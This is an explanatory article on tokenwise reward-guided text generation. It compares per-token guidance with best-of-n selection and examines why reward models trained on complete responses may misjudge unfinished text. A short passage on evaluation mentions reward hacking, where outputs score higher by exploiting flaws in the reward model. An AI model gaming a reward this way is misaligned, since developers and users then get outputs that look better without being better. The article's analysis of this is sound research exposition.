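# Critiques of Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation: When Per-Step Guidance Fails to Improve the Final Output

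## How tokenwise reward guidance works and how best-of-n differs

Tokenwise reward guidance steers what a language model writes without changing the model itself. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, a second model scores the text so far with each of several likely next tokens added, and the tokens with better scores become more probable. The simplest alternative is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n complete answers without guidance, and the one with the highest score is kept.

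Tokenwise reward guidance and best-of-n are both inference-time alignment methods, which push a model's answers towards human preferences while the model is running. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is more common. In RLHF, developers train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then fine-tune the language model to earn high rewards. Fine-tuning is expensive, and developers may have to repeat it when the application or the safety requirements change. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) attribute the growing interest in leaving the model frozen to that cost. They also used the same safety-adjusted reward in methods of both types, and best-of-n outperformed the other inference-time methods. Results like that raise the question of why developers would intervene at every token if choosing among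 finished answers works better.

### Next tokens, rewards and the target

Given a prompt and a prefix (the tokens generated so far), a frozen language model, called the base model, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often from only the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling), and often after a temperature setting has sharpened or flattened the distribution. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats all of these methods as ways of choosing a distribution over next tokens, with greedy decoding putting all the probability on one token. Reward guidance is another way to reshape the base model's distribution.

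The reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x, y). Nobody has a list of correct numbers to train it on. What developers have is comparisons, in which a person saw two responses to the same prompt and picked one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts scores into choice probabilities: the preferred response y_w beats the rejected response y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A gap of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 3 means 95%. Training minimises the loss

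$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the dataset of comparisons. If the model puts the preferred response one point ahead, that pair costs 0.31; if it has the order backwards by one point, the pair costs 1.31.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to every response's score leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary. Also, y_w and y_l are complete responses, which becomes a problem when the reward model is applied to a prefix.

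Going all out for reward would be unwise, since the reward model is imperfect and the base model's fluency is worth keeping. RLHF therefore maximises expected reward minus a penalty of 1/β times the KL divergence from the base model, a measure of how far the new distribution over responses has moved from the old one. As Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, set out, this problem has an exact solution:

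$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big)$$

Here π is the base model, π* is the target distribution, β is the guidance strength, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by e^β, which is about 4.5 when β = 1.5. At β = 0 the target is the base model, and as β grows, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring responses.

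Writing down the target is easy and sampling from it is not. To generate from π* one token at a time, a decoder would need the correct probability of each next token v:

$$\pi^*(v\mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\text{total } \pi^* \text{ of all responses that begin with } y_{<t}v}{\text{total } \pi^* \text{ of all responses that begin with } y_{<t}}$$

where y_{<t} is the prefix. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and 100 tokens still to come, the sum on top has more than 10^447 terms.

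### The tokenwise rule

Tokenwise guidance replaces that sum with one call to the reward model. For each candidate token v it computes

$$\text{score}(v) = \log \pi(v\mid x,y_{<t}) + \beta\, r(x, y_{<t}v)$$

The decoder takes the base model's k most probable next tokens. It appends each one to the prefix, gets a reward for the extended prefix, and adds β times that reward to the token's log-probability to get a score. It then picks the token with the highest score, or samples one with probability proportional to exp(score), which equals the base probability times exp(β × reward). It adds the chosen token to the prefix and repeats the procedure.

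Suppose a user wants help with a job interview and the response so far is "Before the interview, you should". Take three candidates and β = 1.5, with probabilities rescaled to sum to one over the three:

| Next token | Base probability | Reward of extended prefix | Score | Guided probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relax | 0.50 | 0.2 | −0.39 | 26.9% |
| practise | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 53.5% |
| research | 0.20 | 0.6 | −0.71 | 19.6% |

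The score for "practise" is log 0.30 + 1.5 × 1.0 = −1.20 + 1.50 = 0.30. Greedy decoding from the base model would choose "relax", but with guidance it chooses "practise". The choice changes once β exceeds 0.64, because the 0.8 points of extra reward for "practise" then outweigh its lower base probability. At β = 5, "practise" has a probability of 89%, and the base model's probabilities have little effect.

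Now add 10 to all three rewards. Every score rises by 15, every exp(score) grows by the same factor, and the guided probabilities come out unchanged. For any two candidates v and v′ the log-odds are

$$\log\frac{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(v'\mid x,y_{<t})} + \beta\,\big[r(x,y_{<t}v) - r(x,y_{<t}v')\big]$$

so the reward model affects the output only through score differences between sibling tokens, meaning alternative next tokens after the same prefix. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, make the same observation about their version of the rule. It sets an odd and rather demanding standard for a reward model. One that reliably separates good drafts from bad ones across a whole dataset is useless here if it gives siblings nearly equal scores. And small errors in the gap are enough to change the text: in the example, misjudging the difference between "practise" and "relax"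 by 0.46 points flips the greedy choice back.

### Where the method came from

The idea is older than its use for human preferences. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, wanted text with some yes-or-no attribute, such as formality, using nothing from the base model except its output probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a token given that the finished text will have attribute a is proportional to

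$$P(a\mid y_{<t}v)\;\pi(v\mid y_{<t})$$

They estimated the first factor with a small classifier trained on every prefix of each text, labelled with the attribute of the finished text. At each step, they applied the classifier to the 200 most probable tokens. In one test, the method completed couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets, and a rule-based program checked metre, rhyme and sentence ending. Of the completions, 44% passed, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for the base model.

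Taking logarithms turns this into the tokenwise rule with log P(a | prefix) as the reward and β = 1. Yang and Klein noted that multiplying the classifier's output by a constant would give stronger control. They left the constant out because the Bayesian derivation would no longer hold, but later methods all include it.

Deng and Raffel replaced the classifier with a reward model whose outputs fall between 0 and 1, and made β adjustable. To score prefixes, they trained the language model GPT-2 Small to predict a finished text's rating from each of its prefixes, using a squared-error loss that weights later prefixes more heavily. They tested the method on avoiding toxic text and controlling sentiment.

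ARGS (alignment as reward-guided search) brought tokenwise guidance to general human preferences. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) took an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, trained on pairs of complete responses, and applied it unchanged to prefixes. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents ARGS as a generalisation of reward-augmented decoding, though Khanov and colleagues describe the two as concurrent.

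In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) defined a prefix's score as the expected final reward if the base model writes the rest. They trained a scorer to estimate it, either from the final rewards of sampled completions or from the fact that a prefix's score must equal the average score of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. With this score, the tokenwise rule is provably optimal for an objective that weighs reward against KL divergence at each token. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive than RLHF's whole-response objective, so their proof does not show that the method samples from the target distribution.

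Newer work mostly changes where the scores come from. *GenARM* (2024), on which *TARo* (2026) builds, uses a language model as its reward model and defines the reward of a response as the sum of that model's log-probabilities for the tokens. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that scores the whole vocabulary in one call, whereas the earlier methods need a call per candidate. The rule has barely changed. Chittepu and colleagues still wrote it in the ARGS form in July 2026, and they say that token-level methods do not match the exact next-token probabilities of the target.

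### Best-of-n

The best-of-n procedure is short enough to give in full:

1. Sample n complete responses to the prompt, independently, from the base model.
2. Score each complete response with the reward model.
3. Return the response with the highest score and throw the others away.

Best-of-n has no β, and n sets the strength of selection instead. If n = 10, the chance that at least one sample falls in the top tenth of what the base model would write for that prompt, as ranked by the reward model, is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The winner outscores one fresh sample from the base model with probability at most n/(n + 1), which is 91% for n = 10. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves this bound. It holds because each of n + 1 samples is equally likely to be the best, so the best of the first n beats the last with probability n/(n + 1), and ties only lower this probability.

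Best-of-n depends only on how the rewards rank the candidates. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves best-of-n unchanged. In the tokenwise rule, by contrast, doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling β.

Best-of-n does not sample exactly from the target distribution either, but a small change brings it close. Soft best-of-n draws one of the n candidates at random, with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), instead of always taking the top one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that the KL divergence between the target and the resulting distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that soft best-of-n approaches ordinary best-of-n as β becomes very large. Soft best-of-n can therefore approach the target while scoring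 only finished texts.

Best-of-n uses the reward model only on complete texts, the kind it was trained on, and chooses a response only after all the candidates are finished. If a response starts badly and recovers, its score reflects the recovery. Tokenwise guidance chooses a token at every step, and the decoding rule has no way to withdraw it later. In the main ARGS experiments, with k = 10 candidate tokens per step and responses of up to 128 tokens, a full-length response requires 1,280 reward scores. All but the last ten are for text with at least one token still to come.

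Committing early does have an advantage, however. Best-of-n can only return something the base model happened to write, a limit that *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) calls fundamental to methods based on sampling. Suppose a good answer depends on 20 choices like the one in the table, each needing the token with base probability 0.30. An unguided sample makes all 20 correctly about once in 29 billion attempts, so best-of-n would almost never find the answer at any practical n. Guided sampling at 53.5% per choice succeeds about once in 270,000 attempts, and greedy guidance succeeds every time. This is an extreme case, since good answers usually come in many wordings. The arithmetic also assumes correct sibling scores at all 20 points, and wrong scores would compound in the same way toward a bad answer.

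### What counts as an improvement

"Fails to improve the final output" can mean several different things, and a method may fail on one measure while passing another.

The most lenient test of tokenwise guidance is whether the finished text scores higher on the reward model that steered it. Khanov and colleagues evaluated ARGS this way, using the same reward model to guide decoding and to score the results. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the average reward rose from 5.73 under greedy decoding to 6.87, which they report as a relative gain of 19.56%. The percentage means little, because the zero of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would leave the model's preferences unchanged but reduce the gain to about 7%. The direction of the change is still informative. In the same experiments, as the reward was given more weight at each step, the average reward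 of finished responses rose to a peak and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that strong guidance favours short-term reward.

Guided outputs can also score higher without being better, by exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. This is called reward hacking, and Sriraman and Block stress that best-of-n is vulnerable to it too when n is large. A stricter test therefore uses a held-out reward model, one not used for guiding or selecting outputs. Rashid and colleagues evaluated outputs with a different reward model from the one used for guidance, and Deng and Raffel measured toxicity with Perspective API, an outside scoring service.

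Another measure is the win rate, which is how often a judge, either a person or more often a strong language model, prefers one method's response to another's. Sriraman and Block argue that this is more meaningful than average "true" reward in open-ended tasks, where nobody ever observes a true reward and only comparisons are available. Some reported results combine wins and ties. With GPT-4 as the judge on 300 prompts, ARGS won or tied 64% of the time against greedy decoding but only 54% against ordinary top-k sampling. Because the 54% includes ties, ARGS may have lost to top-k sampling more often than it won. Tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics problems, can be scored by accuracy without a judge.

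All of these measures also need a baseline. ARGS was compared with unguided decoding and two forms of fine-tuning but not with best-of-n, so its gain over greedy decoding left open whether the reward model would have helped more by choosing among finished answers. A fair comparison must also hold something fixed. Mudgal and colleagues plot reward against KL divergence, so that a method gets no credit for reward gained by drifting far from the base model. For someone deciding what to run, compute is the natural thing to hold fixed. Guidance calls the reward model at every token, while best-of-n generates n full responses, and if a method wins only by using more compute, the result doesn't show that it makes better use of the reward model.

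## Why reward models can misjudge unfinished text

Tokenwise guidance depends on the scores of prefixes, but Rashid and colleagues proved that training a reward model on complete responses does not constrain those scores. The evidence is mixed on whether the scores are inaccurate in practice. One group found a correlation of 0.97 between partial and final scores, and another found almost none.

### What training leaves open

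According to Theorem 1 in the paper by Rashid and colleagues, a reward model trained to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses may assign any real number as the reward for a given prefix.

Reward models can misjudge unfinished text because the loss contains only the scores of complete responses. Two reward models that agree on every complete response but disagree on every prefix have equal losses on any dataset of comparisons, so minimising the loss cannot favour one over the other, even with more comparisons of the same kind.

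Rashid and colleagues reach the result by counting equations. They write the score of a prefix as a sum of rewards for its individual tokens:

$$r(x, y_{1:i}) = \sum_{j=1}^{i} r(y_j \mid x, y_{1:j-1})$$

Here y_{1:i} means the first i tokens of the response. A response of three tokens gives three equations, one for each length. Suppose training has fixed the score of the complete response at 2 (up to the constant that Bradley-Terry training always leaves free). The three equations cannot determine the five remaining unknowns, which are the three token rewards and the scores of the two shorter prefixes. For example, prefix scores of 0.5 and 1.2 fit the equations, with token rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, but prefix scores of −40 and 300 fit equally well, with token rewards of −40, 340 and −298.

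Training leaves the T − 1 prefix scores of a T-token response unconstrained. Many responses share prefixes, but this adds no constraint, because no equation relates a prefix's score to anything that training has determined.

### When every prefix scores zero

Rashid and colleagues give the extreme example of a reward model that scores every complete response perfectly but gives every prefix a score of 0, so the whole reward comes from the last token. This model would have the lowest possible training loss and would provide all the scores that best-of-n needs.

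Tokenwise guidance would have almost no effect. With every reward at 0 before the last token, the factor exp(β × reward) is 1 for every candidate. In the job-interview example, "relax", "practise" and "research" would keep their base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at any guidance strength. The decoder would make ten reward calls per token and still write what the base model would have written until the last token, when only the punctuation may be left to decide. The target distribution, however, generally differs from the base model at every position.

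A further problem arises if the decoder can end the response at any step. The end marker is then one of the candidates, and because it completes the response, it receives a real reward while all the other candidates score 0. With β = 1.5 and a reward of 2, guidance multiplies the odds of stopping by e^3, or about 20. With a reward of −2, it divides them by about 20. Adding 10 to the score of every complete response, while leaving the prefixes at 0, does not change the training loss, but it multiplies the odds of stopping by another e^15, which is more than three million. The constant changes the odds because it is added to only one candidate's score instead of to all of them equally.

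A reward model could also rank prefixes in the wrong order. If it swapped the correct rewards for "practise" (1.0) and "relax" (0.2), guidance at β = 1.5 would choose "relax" 71% of the time and "practise" 13%. Theorem 1 allows this too, even for a model that ranks all finished responses correctly.

### From "may" to "does"

Theorem 1 shows what the loss permits, but not how often a trained reward model misjudges prefixes or by how much. The proof lets each text's score take any value independently of the others, whereas a real reward model is a neural network that applies the same weights to every text. A response and its first nine-tenths share most of their words, so weights that respond to rudeness in finished answers will probably respond to it in unfinished ones, even though the loss doesn't require this.

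In their abstract, Rashid and colleagues call full-sequence reward models "not compatible with scoring partial sequences", but their proof shows only that compatibility is not guaranteed. The ARGS results rule out the extreme example, in which every prefix scores zero, for at least one reward model. Guidance with that model raised the average reward above that of greedy decoding, whereas all-zero prefix scores would have reproduced the greedy text almost to the end.

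Rashid and colleagues tested this in a small study with people. They sampled 40 Reddit posts, each with two summaries, and divided the posts into four equal groups. They cut the summaries at 25% of their length in one group, 50% in another and 75% in a third, and left the fourth group's summaries whole. Two people picked the more promising summary in each pair or declared a tie. Excluding ties, their choices agreed with the ranking from a reward model trained on complete responses 50% of the time for summaries cut at 25%, 43% for those cut at 50%, 50% for those cut at 75%, and 80% for whole summaries.

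This evidence against the reward model is weaker than it looks. Random guessing would agree with the judges 50% of the time on average, but with only about ten pairs at each length, it would match them on at least eight out of ten about 5% of the time. Each length also used different posts. The problem may also lie with the judges, since Rashid and colleagues concede elsewhere in the paper that human annotators find it hard to compare unfinished texts. If the judges cannot tell which half-written summary will turn out better, even a perfect reward model will agree with them only half the time.

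### Measurements of partial against final reward

Most of the other evidence doesn't involve human judgments. Researchers score a response part-way through and again at the end with the same reward model, then calculate the correlation. Several had a practical reason to hope for a high correlation. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) aims to speed up best-of-n by abandoning weak candidates early. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) and *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, or CARDS (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), present methods that choose a response one short block at a time. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) were producing training data and wanted to know whether a good opening leads to a good response. By contrast, *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calls the scores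 that ordinary reward models give to partial responses "chaotic" and replaces them in its own search method.

| Measured by | Models | Responses | Prefix | Correlation with final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored by ArmoRM | Five per prompt, UltraFeedback instructions | First 100 tokens | 0.81 |
| Quamar and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, scored by DeBERTa-v3-large-v2 | 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset | First 32 tokens | 0.51 |
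| Quamar and colleagues | Same | Same | First 96 tokens | 0.97 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored by Mistral-7B-RM | 1,000 for a single prompt | First 256 tokens | "Substantial" |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-7B | HH-RLHF | Various lengths, ending at natural boundaries | "Strong" |
| Qiu and colleagues | Scored by a Llama-7B reward model | Several for a single AlpacaFarm prompt | First third of up to 192 tokens | "Barely any" |

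Quamar and colleagues also report Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that the partial scores put in the right order minus the share they put in the wrong order. It rises from 0.42 at 32 tokens to 0.84 at 96. Ignoring ties, partial scores therefore ordered 71% of pairs correctly at 32 tokens and 92% at 96. They list their scorer among process reward models, which are trained to score intermediate steps, but they describe it as a general-purpose reward model fine-tuned on human preference data. This makes their figures evidence about roughly the kind of reward model that Theorem 1 covers.

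Sun and colleagues give the example of a request for help stealing money from someone's bank account. One response opened with a refusal and scored 2.92 at 256 tokens and 8.19 at the end, the highest final score of the 1,000 responses. Another began to explain how hackers work and scored −1.88, then −0.50. Stopping every response that scored below 2.92 at 256 tokens would have kept the highest-scoring response and saved about 85% of the tokens, but nobody knows that threshold in advance. Sun and colleagues also calculated the correlation between partial and final scores separately for each of 100 AlpacaFarm prompts. They present the results as charts and describe the relationship as positive.

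Qiu and colleagues tracked how reward scores changed with each sentence of Llama-3-8B's responses. In one answer about statistical variance, the sentence "To estimate the variance of a variable, you can use the following formula:" lowered the score by 6.13 points, and the formula itself raised it by only 0.56. The score took eight more sentences to recover, yet best-of-n selection chose this answer. A method that dropped low-scoring responses after the fifth sentence might well have dropped this one.

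Incompleteness does not explain the reward model's scores very well. The model was trained to rate answers as they stand, so it could fairly give a low score to an answer that announces a formula and then stops, even if that score poorly predicts how good the completed answer would be. But in an answer about Python, the single word "Example:" raised the score by 3.05 points, even though no example followed. The largest gain in the variance answer, 4.47 points, came from the fragment "The sum of the squared differences", which breaks off mid-sentence.

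### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers combine prompts. Reward levels vary a good deal from one prompt to another, as Sun and colleagues point out. Bradley-Terry training even leaves these levels undetermined, since it only ever compares responses to the same prompt. If a prompt's level raises or lowers partial and final scores together, pooling responses to many prompts produces a correlation by itself. Suppose prompt levels vary with a standard deviation of 2. Within each prompt, suppose partial and final scores each vary with a standard deviation of 1 and have no relation to each other at all. The pooled correlation is

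$$\frac{2^2}{2^2 + 1^2} = 0.80$$

A decoder chooses among continuations of a single prompt, so partial scores like these would not help it at all. Wang and colleagues report one coefficient for responses to many prompts, and this effect may account for part of their 0.81. Sun and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues avoid the effect by calculating within single prompts. Quamar and colleagues do not state which calculation they used.

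Short responses raise these correlations further. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their responses had fewer than 100 tokens. For those, the "partial" response is the whole response, so the two scores are identical. If such responses made up 30% of the sample and had the same average and spread as the others, an overall correlation of 0.81 would imply 0.73 for the unfinished responses. If they made up half, it would imply 0.62. These shares are hypothetical, but the overall figure is fairly certain to be too high. The same problem could affect Quamar and colleagues' figure of 0.97. They limited responses to 128 tokens, so a 96-token prefix contains at least three-quarters of the text, and all of it if the response had already ended.

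Prefix length clearly matters, as the rise in correlation from 0.51 to 0.97 shows, but it cannot explain all of the difference between the two studies. Qiu and colleagues scored prefixes of at most 64 tokens and found almost no correlation. Quamar and colleagues describe a steady rise between 32 and 96 tokens, so their correlation at 64 must have been above 0.51. The two groups used different reward models and different kinds of prompt. Qiu and colleagues also drew their conclusion from one prompt, which is weak support for a general claim. The same regression could give a quite different result for another prompt, and the 100 prompts of Sun and colleagues suggest that it often would.

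Where a prefix stops may matter as much as its length. Li and colleagues cut text where the base model becomes uncertain about the next token, measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities. Language models tend to be confident in the middle of a phrase and uncertain at the start of a new one, so these cuts usually fall at the end of a unit of meaning. On HH-RLHF, the rewards for prefixes cut this way correlated more strongly with the final reward than those for other prefixes. The reward model's accuracy at telling preferred responses from rejected ones was also closest to its full-response accuracy on these prefixes. This is probably because a prefix that ends with a finished thought resembles the short complete responses that are common in the reward model's training data.

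Qiu and colleagues repeated the comparison on their single prompt, cutting the text in the same way. Cutting at natural boundaries gave a slightly higher correlation, but it was still very weak. They suggest that their result differs from the CARDS result because of response length, since the CARDS experiments included no responses longer than 128 tokens. Tokenwise guidance can seldom use natural boundaries, because most tokens fall in the middle of a sentence.

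Even a perfect scorer would also face a limit on these correlations, because after 32 tokens the base model may still continue the response well or badly. Suppose a scorer gives each prefix exactly the average final reward of all its possible completions. Its correlation with the reward of one sampled completion can be no higher than the square root of the share of variance that the prefix determines. If the first 32 tokens determine 26% of the variance in final reward, the highest possible correlation is 0.51, the figure Quamar and colleagues found. The coefficient alone does not show whether their reward model was flawless at that length or whether the opening determined much more of the variance and the model missed it.

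The same uncertainty weakens the evidence from *TreeBoN*. A correlation near zero could mean that the reward model misjudged the openings, or that the sampled openings were all about equally promising, which left nothing to predict. Other experiments show that openings can matter a great deal. When Wang and colleagues had Llama or Gemma continue from fewer than ten tokens written by a much stronger model, the final rewards rose significantly. But no reward model had to pick those openings from a set of alternatives.

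### Telling siblings apart

Even a high correlation, measured within single prompts and with short responses excluded, would not show that a reward model can guide generation token by token. The correlations above were computed across separate responses, which may differ in content, tone and length, whereas tokenwise guidance has to rank candidates that share a prefix and differ only in their last token.

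An illustration with invented numbers makes the difference plain. Let the true value of a candidate be the average final reward of its completions, and let these values vary across whole candidates with a standard deviation of 2. The reward model gives each candidate its true value plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between score and true value is then

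$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 0.5^2}} = 0.97$$

If the values and the noise follow normal distributions, Kendall's tau is 0.84. Quamar and colleagues found the same tau at 96 tokens. A reward model with this tau puts two randomly chosen candidates in the right order 92% of the time, which is accurate enough to discard the weaker half of a batch.

Now take two sibling tokens whose true values differ by 0.1. Each score has its own noise, so the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or 0.71. The better token gets the higher score with probability

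$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1}{0.71}\right) = 0.56$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is barely better than a coin. The scorer is the same one as before. Its noise is small compared with the differences between whole candidates and large compared with the difference between these two siblings, and the correlation coefficient reflects only the first comparison.

Noise in the reward model's scores distorts the guided probabilities. At β = 1.5, a true reward gap of 0.1 should multiply the odds of the better token by 1.16, but noise of a typical size multiplies or divides those odds by about 2.9. Raising β doesn't help, because it magnifies both the noise and the true gap.

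Assuming independent noise is probably too pessimistic. Siblings share the prompt and every token but the last, so they should share many of the reward model's errors as well. If the model overrates a cheerful tone, it will overrate both siblings by about the same amount, and the error cancels when their scores are compared. Li and colleagues noticed that longer prefixes score higher on average, but this effect cancels too because siblings are the same length. The table gives the chance of ranking two siblings correctly when their noise is independent and when it has a correlation of 0.9 or 0.99.

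| True gap between siblings | Independent noise | Noise correlation 0.9 | Noise correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% | 67% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1.0 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A reward model can rank close siblings reliably only if nearly all of their noise is shared. Even at a correlation of 0.9, it gets one in three wrong when the gap is 0.1. The evidence here on how much noise siblings share in a real reward model is indirect. Qiu and colleagues scored two responses after every token and found that the scores "fluctuate rapidly", so one extra token can evidently change a score a lot. But each response in that experiment follows one path, and some of the change might be common to all the tokens that could have come next. If every possible next word leaves a sentence unfinished, for example, their scores may all fall together, which would preserve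 their ranking.

Candidates seem to grow more alike as they share more text. Quamar and colleagues measured how much reward scores varied between sampled candidates for the same prompt in each 32-token block. The average variance fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second and by over 75% by the fourth, which halves the standard deviation. They attribute the fall to the language model becoming more certain of what to write. Their search method adds each new block to the best text so far, and if they measured variance this way, the growing shared text would also reduce it. Tokenwise candidates are the extreme case because they share everything except the latest token.

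Some siblings differ widely in expected reward. In the bank-account example, responses that start with "Never" and "Hackers" are heading for very different rewards, and a gap of several points would be clear even with a lot of noise in the scores. Sun and colleagues took their scores much later in the response, however, so their results don't show whether a reward model detects the gap after one word. Confusing two siblings that differ by 0.1 lowers expected reward by only 0.1 points, and confusing two synonyms doesn't lower it at all. The damage from misranking therefore depends on how many choices of middling importance a response contains, and on whether the mistakes add up.

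A direct test of sibling ranking would fix a prefix, take several next tokens, and have the base model complete the response many times from each one. It would then compare the average final rewards with the scores the reward model gave before the completions. This would take a lot of compute. If final rewards vary between completions with a standard deviation of 2, it takes about 3,200 completions per sibling to detect a difference of 0.1 in average reward at two standard errors. A difference of 1 takes only 32 per sibling.

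## What score an unfinished text should get

Checking a reward model's prefix scores against the average final reward of many completions assumes that the average is the right score. Mudgal and colleagues made the same assumption in controlled decoding, and Rashid and colleagues challenged it in their 2025 paper on guidance that needs less computation. In their counterexample, a decoder chooses between two next tokens, A and B. After A, the base model is equally likely to finish with a reward of 6 or −6. After B, it always finishes with a reward of 4. The average is 0 for A and 4 for B, so guidance based on the average favours B, but the best response begins with A.

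Three other scores are possible. In the table, p is a prefix, z is a completion of it, and E is the average over the base model's completions.

| Score of prefix p | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win frequency | Log-odds that a response beginning with p beats its rival in the preference data | 0 | 0 |
| Expected reward | E[r(x, pz)] | 0 | 4 |
| Best-case reward | Largest r(x, pz) over all z | 6 | 4 |
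| Soft value, β = 1 | (1/β) log E[exp(β × r(x, pz))] | 5.31 | 4 |
| Soft value, β = 0.1 | Same | 1.70 | 4 |

The tie in the first row depends on the assumptions that people always prefer the response with the higher reward and that the data include every pairing of A's completions with B's equally often. A then wins half the comparisons, and a loss counts the same whether the losing completion has a reward of −6 or 3.9.

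### Scoring prefixes by how often they win

Rashid and colleagues proposed the win-frequency score as a remedy for their own Theorem 1, which says that training on complete responses leaves prefix scores free. Their method, PARGS (partial alignment as reward-guided sampling), adds a Bradley-Terry loss for every prefix length i:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{w,1:i}) - r(x,y_{l,1:i})\big)$$

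"A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation" proposes cutting the preferred and rejected responses after i tokens and training the reward model to score the preferred piece higher. If one response is shorter, it is padded to the length of the other. Each piece gets the label of the response it came from, without being judged separately, even if the rejected response only went wrong in its last sentence.

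Training on every prefix would take a lot of computation, so they used a random sample. For summaries of Reddit posts, they took an existing reward model and trained it for one more epoch on prefixes. Guided summaries had an average reward of 1.64 when there were as many prefixes as full responses in the dataset. The average was 2.32 with 1.5 times as many prefixes, 2.36 with twice as many, and 2.23 with three times as many. The standard errors are about 0.2, so there is no clear gain beyond 1.5 times.

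Lemma 2 in the same paper states what the scores converge to with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. For prefixes p and q,

$$\sigma\big(r(x,p) - r(x,q)\big) = P_{\text{data}}(\text{a response beginning with } p \text{ beats one beginning with } q)$$

If responses that begin with p win 60% of such comparisons, p scores 0.41 points more than q. The scores are no longer arbitrary, which resolves the problem raised by Theorem 1. The lemma requires that one score per prefix can represent the win rates, which is impossible if p usually beats q, q usually beats s, and s usually beats p.

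Each comparison also provides little information about siblings, which are partial texts that differ only in their last token. Two responses cut to the same length are siblings only at the point where they first diverge. Shorter pieces are identical and have no effect on training, and longer pieces already differ before their last token. A comparison between two 100-token responses therefore contains only one direct comparison of siblings, and its label depends on everything that came afterwards, so the model has to generalise from the other lengths.

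In their 2025 paper, Rashid and colleagues criticised this score with a dataset of three comparisons. Suppose prefix A can lead to the best response or to either of two poor ones, and its sibling B leads to a middling response. The data contain these results:

1. The best response beats the middling one.
2. The middling response beats the first poor one.
3. The middling response beats the second poor one.

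Responses that begin with A win one comparison in three. Let d be the score of A minus the score of B. The training loss at this length is −log σ(d) − 2 log σ(−d), which is smallest when σ(d) = 1/3, or d = −0.69. At β = 1.5, guidance then multiplies the odds of A by 0.35, even though only A leads to the best response.

Rashid and colleagues object that the score depends on how often each completion appears in the data as well as on which completions people prefer. Two more comparisons between the best response and the middling one would raise A's win rate to three in five and reverse the ranking, even if preferences stayed the same. If the base model writes poor responses after A as often as the dataset contains them, a low score for A is justified. But a preference dataset may contain responses from people or from other models, and then its frequencies describe neither what the base model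 nor what the guided decoder would write after A.

### Why the resulting text misses the target

Even with perfect win-frequency scores, tokenwise guidance does not sample from the target distribution. Rashid and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 3. Let π_i be the distribution over i-token prefixes that RLHF would produce if it treated those prefixes as finished texts:

$$\pi_i(p\mid x) \propto \pi(p\mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,p)\big)$$

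The theorem says that the guided probability of token v after a prefix p of length i − 1 is

$$\pi_{\text{guided}}(v\mid x,p) \propto \frac{\pi_i(pv\mid x)}{\pi_{i-1}(p\mid x)}$$

The proof starts from the weight the tokenwise rule gives v, which is π(v | x, p) × exp(β × r(x, pv)). Dividing the weights by exp(β × r(x, p)) doesn't change the next-token probabilities, because that factor is the same for every sibling. The base probability π(v | x, p) equals π(pv | x) / π(p | x). Collecting the terms gives π_i / π_{i−1}, apart from constants.

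The ratio's numerator and denominator come from two distributions that RLHF has tuned separately, one for texts of i tokens and one for texts of i − 1 tokens. If both came from the same distribution, the ratio would be that distribution's ordinary next-token probability, but the two distributions generally disagree. In the 6-or-−6 example at β = 1, with A and B equally likely under the base model, the win-frequency scores tie, so guidance chooses A half the time. In the target distribution, 78.7% of responses begin with A.

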